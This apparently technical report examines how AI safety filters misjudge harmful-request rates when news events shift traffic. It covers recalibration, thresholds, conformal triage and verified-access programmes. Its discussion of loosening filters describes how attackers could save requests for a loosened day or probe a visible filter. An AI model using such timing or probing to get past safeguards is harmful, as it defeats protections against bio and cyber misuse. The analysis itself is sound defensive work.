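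Some errors cancel out. Suppose worried members of the public send vaguer questions, which the classifier flags at 5% and 0.25% instead of 20% and 1%. The repair then gives an estimate of 5,000 lookalikes instead of 20,000, but still gives 100 harmful messages. The harmful count depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two flag rates for lookalikes, which is still 20 to 1. In the failed estimate, the ratio had changed to 10 to 1.

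An operator could instead separate messages by topic and estimate the base rate within each one. Suppose software could pick out all 20,100 messages that are lookalikes or harmful. The two-class formula, applied to this group at the usual threshold, would correctly return 100 harmful messages. But if the classifier flagged 21% of lookalikes instead of the assumed 20%, the formula would return about 390.

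Garg and colleagues give the general condition for a unique answer, which is that no class's distribution of outputs can be a weighted combination of the other classes' distributions. Classes whose messages have identical text always fail this condition, because identical messages get the same score and adding thresholds can't separate them.

Lipton and colleagues suggest merging two classes when the classifier can't distinguish them. If the operator merges harmful messages with lookalikes, the formula returns about 15,500 messages instead of the true 20,100. The estimate is too low because harmful messages, which the classifier flags more often than lookalikes, now make up a smaller share of the merged class. It is still a useful estimate of the size of the surge, but it doesn't show how many messages are harmful.

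To bring the error in the three-class estimate below about 50 harmful messages, the operator must know the 1% flag rate for lookalikes to within 0.14 percentage points. A standard error that small requires about 5,000 labelled lookalikes from the current event. Labelling the 270 messages above the stricter threshold would be much easier. Specialists would find about 60 harmful ones, and dividing by the 60% true-positive rate gives 100, with a standard error of about 13. This calculation doesn't use the flag rate for lookalikes, but it assumes that the classifier still catches 60% of harmful messages, which the operator can't confirm from the flagged messages alone.

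## Recalibrating scores and resetting thresholds

An operator who has an estimate of the new base rate can correct every score with one multiplication, without retraining the classifier. The correction can be no better than the estimate, and it also depends on which kind of shift the event caused.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is harmful equal the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often that input occurs among harmful inputs than among harmless ones. Pure prior shift changes the prior odds and leaves the likelihood ratio alone. The operator can therefore divide out the old prior odds and multiply by the new ones. If s is a calibrated score, π the old base rate and π′ the new one, then

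new odds = s/(1 − s) × R, where R = [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves an equivalent formula for probabilities. The proof uses only the likelihood ratio, which the old score already contains. This helps because nobody knows how often a particular message occurs within either class. Each iteration of the Saerens method begins with the same correction.

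If the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, R is 0.099 and a score of 0.50 becomes 0.09. The ranking of inputs doesn't change, so the correction affects only how many the operator flags.

An operator could also retrain the classifier on old examples, weighting each one by its class's new share divided by its old share, as Zhang mentions. Elkan argued against relying on changes to the class balance of training data, because they had little effect on the standard learning methods of the time. He recommended training on the data as they are and then using the classifier's estimated probabilities to make decisions.

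### Deriving a threshold from the costs of errors

Let p be the corrected chance that an input is harmful. If a wrongful flag costs F and a miss costs M, flagging the input has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when p is at least

t = F / (F + M).

If a miss and a wrongful flag are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01. Elkan points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose the whole amount if the payment were fraudulent. A safety filter could likewise use a lower threshold for questions about pathogens than for questions about shoplifting.

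The operator can apply this threshold without rewriting any scores. An input passes it when s/(1 − s) × R is at least t/(1 − t), so the threshold on the old score scale has odds of

[t/(1 − t)] / R.

When the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the odds that an input is harmful fall by a factor of about 10. If false positives and misses have equal weight, the threshold on the original score rises from 0.50 to 0.91. Giving a false positive ten times the weight of a miss, as Kramár and colleagues did for their cyberattack probes, would also put the threshold at 0.91 on a calibrated score. The two changes have the same effect because having ten times as many harmless inputs for each harmful one adds as much to the total weighted error as counting each false positive ten times.

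In the chat service example, the usual and stricter thresholds divide messages into three bands. The table shows what share of the messages in each band is harmful.

| | Normal day | Outbreak day |
|---|---|---|
| Above the stricter threshold | 75% | 22% |
| Between the thresholds | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Below both | 0.001% | 0.001% |

On a normal day, the service's usual threshold flags messages with a 4.2% chance of being harmful, which makes sense only if a miss is at least 23 times as bad as a wrongful flag. On the outbreak day, the same threshold makes sense only if a miss is at least 143 times as bad.

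### Feeding in a mistaken estimate

Suppose the service considers the two errors equally bad and gives each message a score equal to its band's share on a normal day: 0.75, 0.042 or 0.00001. Its threshold is therefore 0.50, so it flags only the top band. During the outbreak, the surge of lookalikes makes the two-class formula wrongly estimate a base rate of 0.43% instead of 0.01%. This makes R about 43 and lowers the threshold from 0.50 to about 0.02.

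Messages in the middle band, which score 0.042, now exceed the threshold. The service flags 4,580 messages instead of 270, and only 30 of the additional ones are harmful.

The threshold should have moved the other way. Only 22% of the top band is harmful on the outbreak day, so an operator who weighs false alarms and misses equally shouldn't flag even that band. A perfect estimate of the base rate wouldn't have revealed this, because the true base rate is still 0.01%, so R would be 1 and the top band would keep its score of 0.75.

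A correction with three classes gets the right answer. On a normal day, 75% of the top band is harmful, 12.5% is lookalikes and 12.5% is ordinary. The outbreak multiplies these classes by 1, 20 and 0.98, respectively. Applying the multipliers and rescaling the shares to total 100% gives 22% harmful. The operator needs old labels that distinguish lookalikes from ordinary messages, and an estimate of how much each class has changed.

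The estimate also depends on which threshold the service uses to count messages. Few lookalikes score above the stricter threshold, so they distort that count less. If the service applied the two-class formula to that count, it would estimate a base rate of 0.042%. That is still four times too high, but the threshold would fall only to 0.19, which changes no decisions in this example.

### When the old scores were already wrong

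The correction also magnifies errors in the original scores. Suppose a message scores 0.1% but has a true chance of 0.2%. After a twentyfold rise in the base rate, the corrected score is 2.0% and the true chance is 3.9%, so an error of 0.1 percentage points has grown to almost 2 points.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) prove a limit on this growth in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*. The error after correction is at most 2κ times the old calibration error, plus a term for errors in the estimated class shares. To find κ, they divide each class's new share by its old one, then divide the largest of these ratios by the smallest. If harmful messages rise from 100 to 2,000 per million, κ is about 20, and the guarantee allows about a fortyfold increase in error.

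Sorting labelled examples into score bands and replacing each score with the observed share of harmful examples in its band reduces the original error. The prior-odds correction is then applied to the bands. With ten bands, the method's guarantee requires about 1,300 labelled examples in every band for a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The chat service has only 80 messages a day above its stricter threshold, so collecting that many would take more than two weeks. The guarantee covers all the bands at once and is conservative. For the top band alone, about 290 labels would normally give the same margin.

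*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) suggests using some of the newly labelled data to improve the scores, because correcting only the class shares leaves the original miscalibration uncorrected.

Uncertainty about the new base rate widens the range over which scores must be accurate. Flores and colleagues note that a prior adjustment can handle any known shift but can't account for uncertainty about its size. They propose calibrating scores across the whole range of thresholds that the plausible base rates imply. If the chat service knows only that the base rate lies between 0.01% and 0.2%, its equal-cost threshold could be anywhere from 0.50 down to 0.05. Scores need to be accurate in that range, but an error that moves a score from 0.6 to 0.9 wouldn't affect any decision.

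### Adapting continuously

An operator may not know when an event begins or ends, so Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, update the correction after every input, without using true labels. They apply the inverted confusion matrix to one input at a time. In the chat service, a flagged message would give an estimated base rate of 111%, and an unflagged one would give −0.08%. Neither is a possible base rate, but under prior shift the average of these estimates over many messages converges on the true base rate.

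The researchers tried three ways of using these estimates. The first averages all the estimates since the start, and the second averages only those in a recent window. The third, online gradient descent, makes a small change to the correction after each input, in the direction that should reduce errors.

One test of the methods used CIFAR-10 photographs, switching between a period when 55% of the images showed dogs and one when 55% showed cats. Another used a real stream of 58,437 computer science papers, sorted by date, which a classifier assigned to 23 fields. The table shows error rates in percent.

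| Method | Switch every 1,000 images | Switch every 10,000 images | Computer science papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 11.62 | 11.63 | 27.21 |
| Best fixed correction, chosen in hindsight | 10.24 | 10.24 | 25.56 |
| Average of all estimates | 10.25 | 10.33 | 25.62 |
| Window of 100 | 8.85 | 8.46 | 30.14 |
| Window of 1,000 | 11.16 | 7.84 | 26.09 |
| Window of 10,000 | 10.26 | 10.83 | 25.87 |
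| Gradient descent | 10.21 | 10.05 | 25.70 |

A window can do much better than the other methods, but only if its length suits the pace of change. The window of 1,000 did well when the classes switched every 10,000 images and badly when they switched every 1,000, because for much of each period it still mostly reflected the previous one. On the real papers, the window of 100 was worse than no adaptation at all. Wu and colleagues recommend gradient descent as the most reliable choice.

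They prove an upper limit on regret, the difference between the method's average error and that of the best fixed correction chosen in hindsight. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of inputs, so four times as many inputs halve it. But a fixed correction is a weak standard for a world event, since no single threshold suits both the quiet weeks and the surge.

*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter standard, dynamic regret, which compares the method with the best model for each individual round. The upper bound on total regret over T rounds is proportional to V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is the sum of all the changes in class shares, so the guarantee weakens as the shares change more.

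An estimate needs large adjustments to follow a sudden jump, but these add noise when conditions are stable. ATLAS runs several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that seem to be making fewer errors. It needs nine copies for 10,000 rounds. In tests on artificial data with frequent random jumps, the error rate was 7.8% for an unadapted model, 6.4% for Wu and colleagues' gradient descent and 4.0% for ATLAS. A variant of ATLAS that analysed each round's unlabelled inputs before classifying them reached 3.2%. Under slow, steady drift, averaging all past estimates worked best, with an error rate of 4.7% against 5.4% for ATLAS.

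*Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) also gives methods with an optimal guarantee on dynamic regret, even when the amount of drift in class shares is not known in advance. These methods often improved accuracy by 1 to 3%.

These guarantees limit an average or a total over many rounds, so they don't ensure a quick response to a particular jump. A filter can be wrong throughout the first day of an event and still satisfy them. When harm is rare, they also do little to limit errors on harmful messages. If harmful messages rise from 0.01% to 0.2% of traffic, V increases by only 0.0038, and a filter that flagged nothing would still be right 99.8% of the time.

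How quickly the chat service can adjust depends on how many messages it needs for a useful estimate. Suppose harmful messages rise from 100 to 2,000 a day after 30 quiet days. After the first day of the surge, averaging all past estimates would put the number at about 160 a day. A window of 1,000 messages would contain two or three flags, too few to be useful. A window of 100,000 messages fills in 2.4 hours and would give an estimate of about 200 harmful messages in the window, with a standard error of 18.

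That would be fast enough for most events, but all these methods assume pure prior shift. In a surge of lookalikes, the same window would produce the mistaken estimate of 0.43% just as quickly, and the threshold would fall within hours without anyone deciding to lower it.

### Recalibrating without new labels

*LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024) estimates the scores' calibration error on new traffic without new labels, then adjusts the scores to reduce that error.

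They again divide scores into bands. Under prior shift, the share of a band that is now harmful is

w × (share of old inputs that were harmful and in the band) / (share of new inputs in the band),

where w is the new base rate divided by the old one. In the earlier example of a classifier with two scores, harmful inputs in the upper group made up 9% of old traffic, the base rate tripled and the upper group grew to 34% of new traffic. The formula gives 3 × 9% / 34%, or 79%, in agreement with the Saerens method. LaSCal then applies temperature scaling, with the temperature that brings the scores closest to these estimated shares.

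The table shows the average calibration error on four collections with simulated prior shift (lower is better). Ordinary temperature scaling uses only old labels. The third row shows the Saerens method combined with the recalibration that Alexandari and colleagues recommended.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Amazon reviews | Wildlife photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 10.62 | 70.47 | 19.19 | 19.36 |
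| Ordinary temperature scaling | 4.88 | 28.54 | 6.10 | 17.33 |
| Saerens method with recalibration | 4.39 | 26.43 | 3.05 | 19.31 |
| LaSCal | 4.63 | 5.87 | 3.38 | 14.71 |

LaSCal was far ahead on CIFAR-100, but the recalibrated Saerens method was slightly better on two of the other datasets. LaSCal also beat ordinary temperature scaling on reviews by new customers and photographs from new locations, where the inputs changed along with the class proportions.

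In a test closer to a safety filter, the researchers used images of lymph nodes with and without tumours. The old data had five healthy images for every image with a tumour, and the new data had as many as four tumour images for every healthy one. The estimated calibration error stayed close to the true error, but the estimate became less certain as the shift grew. With 1,000 images the estimate was too high, and the researchers say about 4,000 are enough. For a filter, the limit is the number of harmful examples rather than the total, and 4,000 messages to the chat service would usually contain no harmful ones. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that the class ratios can be unreliable when a class has few examples.

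Changing the temperature also cannot correct a two-class filter for prior shift, which moves all the odds in the same direction. A score of 0.50 stays at 0.50 at any temperature, so an operator who considers false alarms and misses equally bad would flag exactly the same messages as before.

The band formula is still useful as a warning, because an impossible share shows that the event wasn't pure prior shift. For example, if the chat service enters the mistaken estimate from the outbreak, w is 43, and the formula gives a harmful share of about 960% for messages above the stricter threshold.

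### Recalibrating with a few new labels

Labels from the new traffic make recalibration easier, and old labels still help. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the best way to recalibrate under prior shift is to apply the recalibration that suited the old traffic and then correct for the new class shares. The abundant old labels can be used to learn how scores relate to probabilities. New labels are then needed only to estimate the class shares, which takes far fewer labels than relearning the whole relation.

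The sample size needed to estimate the new base rate grows as the harmful class becomes rarer. If the base rate has fallen from 50% to 10%, a random sample of 100 new inputs contains about ten harmful ones, enough to estimate that the new rate is roughly between 4% and 16%. At the chat service's base rate of 0.01%, a random sample would need 100,000 messages to contain about ten harmful ones.

Labelling within score bands avoids this problem and doesn't assume prior shift. On the outbreak day, a random sample of 100 messages from above the stricter threshold would contain about 22 harmful ones, so the operator would learn that the harmful share of that band had fallen from 75% to between 14% and 30%. The middle band needs a larger sample because so little of it is harmful. A sample of 300 messages would contain about 13 harmful ones at the normal share of 4.2%, and about two at the outbreak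 share of 0.7%. Five specialists could label all 400 messages in four hours.

The operator can use these shares directly in the cost rule. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrongful flag, t is 2%, and the operator should flag the middle band on a normal day but not during the outbreak. Elkan similarly recommended finding the threshold from data instead of trusting the scores when a classifier ranks inputs well but reports probabilities that are too extreme.

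### Conformal prediction under prior shift

Conformal prediction gives each input a set of possible labels. For a safety filter, the set may contain "harmless", "harmful", both or neither. An operator could let messages through when the set contains only "harmless" and send uncertain ones to a reviewer.

To construct the sets, the operator takes n labelled examples and gives each an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the true label. The operator sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a cutoff. A new input's set contains every label for which 1 minus the classifier's probability is no higher than the cutoff. If new inputs resemble the labelled ones, the set contains the true label at least 1 − α of the time, so an α of 10% gives coverage of at least 90%.

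Podkopaev and Ramdas show that prior shift can break the guarantee, first with three artificial classes whose shares change from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, and then with data on wine quality. They correct for the shift by weighting each old example by the ratio of its class's new share to its old one. The guarantee then holds exactly if the ratios are known, but only in the limit of large samples if the operator estimates them from unlabelled traffic.

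Another version calculates a separate cutoff for each class from that class's examples. Its guarantee applies within each class, so it holds however the class shares change, without an estimate of the new base rate. However, it produces larger sets, so people have more uncertain inputs to review. Each class also needs enough labelled examples of its own.

A surge of harmless messages that resemble harmful ones would change the mix within the harmless class and break the guarantee for that class, but the guarantee for harmful messages would still hold if attackers kept writing as before.

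### A triage rule that released true cases

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the combination of a prevalence correction and conformal prediction, using models that predict whether a lung cancer patient will die within two years. Patients whose prediction set contained only "low risk" were released without review, and all others went to a clinician.

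The researchers applied models developed on one group of patients to a second group in which deaths were less common. Of the 123 patients in the second group, 28 (22.8%) died within two years. The researchers repeatedly split this group at random, using 31 patients to fit the correction, 31 to set the conformal cutoff and 61 to evaluate the result. The correction added the same constant to the log odds of every score. They chose the constant so that the average score matched the observed death rate.

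The table gives average results over 200 divisions for the model based on clinical data, with α at 10%.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent for review | 100% | 42.5% |
| Coverage, all patients | 91.7% | 91.0% |
| Coverage, patients who died | 100% | 61.0% |
| Patients who died but had been released | 0% | 39.0% |

The correction cut the reviewers' work by more than half and kept overall coverage above 90%. But the rule now released 39% of the patients who went on to die, and in the worst 5% of the divisions it released at least 77% of them.

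Overall coverage of 90% allows this. The sets may omit the true label for 10% of all patients, and all of those could be patients who died. Since deaths make up only 22.8% of the group, the sets could omit the true label for up to 44% of the patients who died. In general, if the sets may omit the true label for a fraction α of all patients, the guaranteed coverage for a class with share π is 1 − α/π, or zero if α is larger than π. Most of the patients whose data were used to set the cutoff had survived, so the cutoff mainly reflected how well the model did on survivors.

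Separate cutoffs for each class reduced the share of deaths released to 1.7%, but 95.6% of patients then needed review. At α of 10%, a class needs at least nine labelled examples for a usable cutoff, and samples of 31 patients averaged about seven deaths. With fewer than nine deaths, the rule can't exclude "high risk" for any patient, so it releases nobody. Increasing the sample to 61 patients still left 85% of patients needing review.

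With or without the correction, a second model, based on medical images, released about 41% of the patients who died. For comparison, the researchers also ran a conformal method designed for label shift. It released 84.5% of the patients who died when used with the imaging model, and no patients at all when used with the clinical model.

The study is small, with only about 14 deaths in each evaluation group. The 200 divisions all reused the same patients, and the researchers left out patients whose two-year outcome was unknown, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other hospitals. The weakness of the guarantee does carry over because it follows from arithmetic, and it gets worse as the dangerous class becomes rarer.

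### How a safety filter can fail in the same way

For a safety filter, releasing a true case means letting a harmful message through. Harmful messages make up 0.01% of the chat service's traffic, so the filter could miss every one of them and still meet a guarantee of 99.99% coverage.

On a quiet day, a correction could stop the filter from flagging anything. With only 300 lookalikes, the two-class formula estimated −55 harmful messages, which an automatic system might replace with zero. At a base rate of zero, every corrected score is zero. All 100 harmful messages would then go through, yet the filter's overall accuracy would rise from 99.94% to 99.99% because it would no longer make its roughly 560 wrongful flags. Complaints and reviewers' workload would also fall.

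An operator can prevent this extreme case by setting a minimum for the estimated base rate and limiting how far the threshold can move without human approval. The operator can also test a proposed threshold on stored harmful messages before using it. The test takes minutes, but it can't show how the filter would handle harmful messages written in a new way.

Li and colleagues used separate groups of patients to fit the correction, set the cutoff and judge the result. The same practice would suit a safety filter, since a correction usually looks better on the labels used to fit it than on new ones. They also eventually learned which of the released patients had died, an advantage that a filter's operator usually lacks.

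### What an operator can do on the first day

| Method | What it needs | Whether the first day can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-odds correction | Calibrated scores and a good estimate of the new base rate | The calculation is immediate, but a surge of lookalikes spoils an estimate made without labels |
| Continuous adaptation | Known error rates and enough traffic, about 100,000 messages for the chat service | Yes, within hours, but only under pure prior shift |
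| LaSCal | Old labels, thousands of new inputs and reliable class ratios | Traffic is plentiful, but the ratios have the same weakness as the base rate |
| New labels for the class shares | A random sample with several harmful inputs | Rarely, when harm is as uncommon as 0.01% |
| New labels within score bands | About 400 labels for the chat service | Yes, in about four hours with five specialists |
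| A separate conformal cutoff for harmful inputs | At least 9 harmful examples to limit misses to 10%, or 99 to limit them to 1% | Old examples will do if attackers write as before; new ones are scarce |

Labelling within score bands is the most dependable of these methods on the first day, because it directly measures the share of true positives in each band of current traffic. Until those labels arrive, an operator who isn't sure the event is pure prior shift has no sound basis for an automatic correction in either direction.

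Harmful messages that score below every threshold still go undetected. The roughly 60 harmful messages that specialists would find above the stricter threshold can't be used to set a conformal limit on misses, because the filter had already caught them all.

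## Whether a safety filter should be loosened during an event

When a surge of lookalikes makes a filter wrong more often, one remedy is to loosen it until the surge has passed. Meta did the opposite in October 2023, lowering its thresholds because it expected more violations. The argument for loosening rests on four claims:

1. The filter blocks many more harmless people during the event.
2. Each wrongful block does more damage in an emergency than on a normal day.
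3. Harmful requests don't rise in proportion.
4. The operator can tell that this is so while the event is still under way.

If all four are true, a threshold that was a reasonable compromise before the event now flags too much, and the operator has grounds to change it.

### The trade in the worked example

Moving the chat service to its higher threshold loosens the filter, because fewer messages score high enough to be flagged. The change lets through 30 more harmful messages a day and prevents about 680 wrongful flags on a normal day, or 4,280 on the outbreak day. It is therefore worthwhile only if missing one harmful message is less bad than about 23 wrongful flags on a normal day, or 143 on the outbreak day.

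The table shows the daily gain or loss from loosening, measured in wrongful flags, for three views of how bad a miss is.

| Cost of one miss | Normal day | Outbreak day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrongful flags | gain of 380 | gain of 3,980 |
| 50 wrongful flags | loss of 820 | gain of 2,780 |
| 1,000 wrongful flags | loss of 29,320 | loss of 25,720 |

The outbreak changes the best choice only if a miss is between 23 and 143 times as bad as a wrongful flag. If it is 10 times as bad, the service should use the stricter threshold for flagging all year, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the service should keep its usual threshold even during the outbreak. Fairly minor harms, such as help with a petty scam, could plausibly fall in the range where the filter should be loosened only during the event.

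Whether to loosen the filter also depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose a wrongful flag ends the conversation, and a miss is 100 times as bad. Loosening the filter during the outbreak then reduces the total harm from errors. If the service instead reroutes flagged questions to a weaker model, and this makes a wrongful flag only a fifth as harmful, a miss becomes 500 times as bad as a wrongful flag and loosening no longer reduces the total harm.

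### Objections to the four claims

During an event the filter blocks more harmless people, but each person's chance of being flagged stays the same. A nurse who asks about a pathogen has a 20% chance of a flag whether 1,000 people ask that day or 20,000. If that chance was acceptable before the event, it is not obvious why a larger number of people asking should make it unacceptable. The argument for loosening the filter is that each flag is now less likely to be right. For a message between the two thresholds, the chance of harm falls from 4.2% to 0.7%, about a sixth of what it was.

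It is less certain that each block does more harm during an event. A block harms a doctor treating an infected patient more than it harms a student when there is no outbreak, but most of the extra questions in an outbreak probably come from curious or worried people who can look elsewhere. If a block does 50 times the usual harm to 1% of the people wrongly flagged and half the usual harm to the other 99%, the average harm is almost exactly what it was before the event. A miss can also do more harm during an event, for example when the filter lets through help with exploiting a newly disclosed security flaw. If the harm from a miss and the harm from a block both double, the break-even calculation gives the same answer.

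Loosening can make sense even if harmful requests rise. In the example, they could rise about sixfold before the break-even figure fell back to its normal 23. If they rose tenfold, the figure would fall to 14, and some operators who normally use the stricter threshold would have reason to lower it. Dangerous requests showed no sign of rising during the hantavirus outbreak, so the claim is plausible there. It is much more doubtful after a software flaw is disclosed, because the disclosure gives attackers and defenders the same reason to ask.

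An operator needs reliable labels to know all this. Harmful messages that score below both thresholds don't matter here, because the filter misses them either way. The operator needs only the harmful share of messages that score between the thresholds. If only lookalikes have surged, a sample of 300 messages from that band should contain about two harmful ones. But if specialists can't decide on 15 others, the harmful share of the sample could be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.7%. That range includes the normal 4.2%, so the sample wouldn't clearly support loosening the filter. Specialists are most likely to have this difficulty in biology, where harm often depends on intent.

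### When one miss could be catastrophic

For the gravest harms, the expected loss of life from a miss is a very small probability multiplied by a very large death toll. Suppose one missed message in a million contributes to an attack that kills 10,000 people. Each miss then causes 0.01 deaths on average, and the 30 extra misses a day cause 0.3. Loosening the filter during the outbreak would save lives on balance only if more than about one in every 14,000 wrongful flags led to a death. That seems unlikely when most of the people affected can get their answer elsewhere.

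If the chance were one in 100 million, loosening would be worthwhile even if only one in every 1.4 million wrongful flags led to a death. Nobody knows the true probability to within a factor of 100. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* explains why it is hard to estimate. Language models help inexperienced people search the literature and work through laboratory procedures, but an attacker still needs a laboratory, equipment and trained staff. The report describes these physical obstacles as important but weakening.

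The surge of lookalikes raises the break-even figure only about sixfold, from 23 to 143, which is small beside that uncertainty. An operator that kept a strict filter because a miss might be as bad as a million wrongful flags has no reason to loosen it after that rise. This is roughly Anthropic's position on biology.

A strict filter can also contribute to a catastrophe. In a severe pandemic, a block that delayed a vaccine by a week could lead to many deaths, and the Belfer Center warns that badly designed rules could slow biomedical research as well as permit misuse. This is a serious objection to keeping the filter strict, but it concerns a small number of researchers and clinicians. If the operator can identify them, loosening the filter for everyone is an unnecessarily risky way to help them.

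### A rule that people can anticipate

The break-even calculation treats the number of harmful messages as fixed, but a known policy of loosening the filter could change that number. If people with bad intentions expected the filter to be loosened whenever a certain kind of news broke, some would wait for such news, because their chance of getting a message past the classifier would rise from 10% to 40%. If they saved a week's messages for one loosened day, the service would receive 700 harmful messages that day and miss 210 more than at its usual threshold. The break-even figure would fall to about 20, below its level on a normal day.

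Loosening the filter only for questions about the event gives a better tradeoff between missed harmful messages and wrongful flags, but it makes the rule easier to exploit, because anyone who follows the news could guess which subject has the weakest filter. If 10 of the 100 daily harmful messages concern the outbreak, the narrower change lets three more through. It prevents about 3,600 wrongful flags on the 19,000 additional lookalikes, so it is worthwhile as long as one missed harmful message does less harm than about 1,200 wrongful flags.

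The operator can reduce this risk by requiring evidence from labelled traffic, not just headlines, before loosening the filter. It can also set an expiry date for the change, and end it earlier if continued labelling shows a rise in harmful messages. Secrecy helps less, because users can probe a filter whose decisions they can see. An attacker also has to wait for a suitable event. Nobody knows when the next outbreak will come, but serious software flaws are disclosed often enough that the wait may be short. Attackers could still exploit a change they anticipated, so a sensible rule would exclude subjects where a single success could be catastrophic.

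### Responses that leave the threshold alone

An operator can instead help the people it wrongly blocks without changing the filter for everyone else.

| Response | How quickly it helps | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Access for verified professionals | At once for existing members; days or weeks for new applicants | The general public and professionals who can't meet the requirements |
| Human review | Minutes per flag, until a queue forms | People who need an immediate answer and customers whose data staff may not read |
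| Fast appeals | Hours, with enough staff | People who give up or don't know they can appeal |
| Retraining on the new lookalikes | Several weeks in Anthropic's biology revision | People who ask before it is finished, and professionals whose work the policy still blocks |

### Access for verified professionals

Verified access is most useful if a few people suffer most of the harm from wrongful blocks. In the earlier example, where a wrongful block does 50 times the usual harm to 1% of users, exempting that 1% would remove about half the total harm, even though it would prevent only about 45 of the 4,490 wrongful flags on the outbreak day.

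The fullest public description of such a scheme is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Its three tiers differ in the work they permit:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
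| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

A two-day identity check is quick, but still slow for responding to a software flaw. An administrator who applied on 21 October, when PHP published its patches, and was approved on schedule would have gained access two days later, as attempts to exploit the flaws surged. A company that reaches Mythos through a cloud provider waits about five more business days after approval. The programme therefore mainly helps people who joined before the event.

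Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* excludes users of the company's free plan. Individual applicants need a government photo ID, and organisations must show that they control access to their accounts. A security firm needs separate approval to use the programme on a client's systems, which takes about a week. According to an October version of the programme's page, Anthropic may also turn down organisations because of the legal environment they work in, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Some of these organisations would be among the first to respond to a large cyberattack.

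Approval doesn't remove all the false positives either. Anthropic warns members that its classifiers may still block work their tier allows.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) compares the responses to different users who asked for the same demonstration of a publicly disclosed flaw in software for building websites. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or offered safer help, such as a tool to check which version of the software a server runs. Verified defenders received the demonstration. Testing a live system required a third level of access, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a limited group responsible for critical infrastructure.

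The developers of that software announced the flaw in December 2025, and OpenAI published its comparison in May 2026, so the default filter was still blocking the request five months after disclosure, when many defenders no longer needed the help. But the safer answer would have been enough for an administrator who only wanted to know whether a server was exposed, so a partial answer can make a wrongful flag much less harmful.

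Access to the newest specialised models is narrower. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 and directs interested security teams to a programme called Daybreak (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers would have the model at first, because of fears that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands.

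Verified access has come more slowly in biology. When Anthropic revised its filter in August, it still described giving professional biologists access to Fable 5's full abilities as a goal. Anthropic now invites them to apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so approved scientists can use abilities that Fable's filter blocks. Approval for cybersecurity work leaves the biology safeguards in place.

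OpenAI limits its life science programme to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety controls and intended use. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers". The scientist who asked ChatGPT for help with a Lassa vaccine would have needed to work for such an institution to get access. A local outbreak is likely to involve hospitals and laboratories that had no reason to arrange access in advance.

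Verification also can't establish what a person intends, as the working scientists in Anthropic's misuse report illustrate, but it makes misuse easier to trace. Anthropic normally requires members of its cybersecurity programme to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse over time instead of judging each message alone.

### Human review and appeals

If a specialist needs three minutes per flag, the chat service's 789 flags on a normal day take about 39 hours, or a full day's work for five people. The 4,580 flags on the outbreak day take 229 hours, so the service would need 29 specialists. With only five, the queue would grow by about 190 hours of work every day, and most people would wait too long for the review to be useful.

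When messages are queued for review, the best order depends on the goal. To catch attackers, specialists should begin with the 270 messages above the stricter threshold, of which 60 are harmful. Five specialists could review these in under three hours. If the goal is to help people who were wrongly blocked, they should begin with the 4,310 messages between the thresholds, more than 99% of which are harmless, but this would take the same five specialists more than five days.

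Some customers can't use human review. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme requires human review of automated flags by default, but Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support it. Bedrock customers can therefore join only if they have an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules.

Reviewers have less work if they see only the cases that users appeal. On YouTube in spring 2020, users appealed fewer than 3% of removals. At 3%, the chat service would receive about 135 appeals from harmless users on the outbreak day, which one specialist could handle in seven hours. But the 97% of harmless users who didn't appeal would get no help. A prominent appeal button would increase both the share of users who appeal and the reviewers' workload. Attackers can appeal too, and a reviewer who sees only a plausible question has little basis for refusing them.

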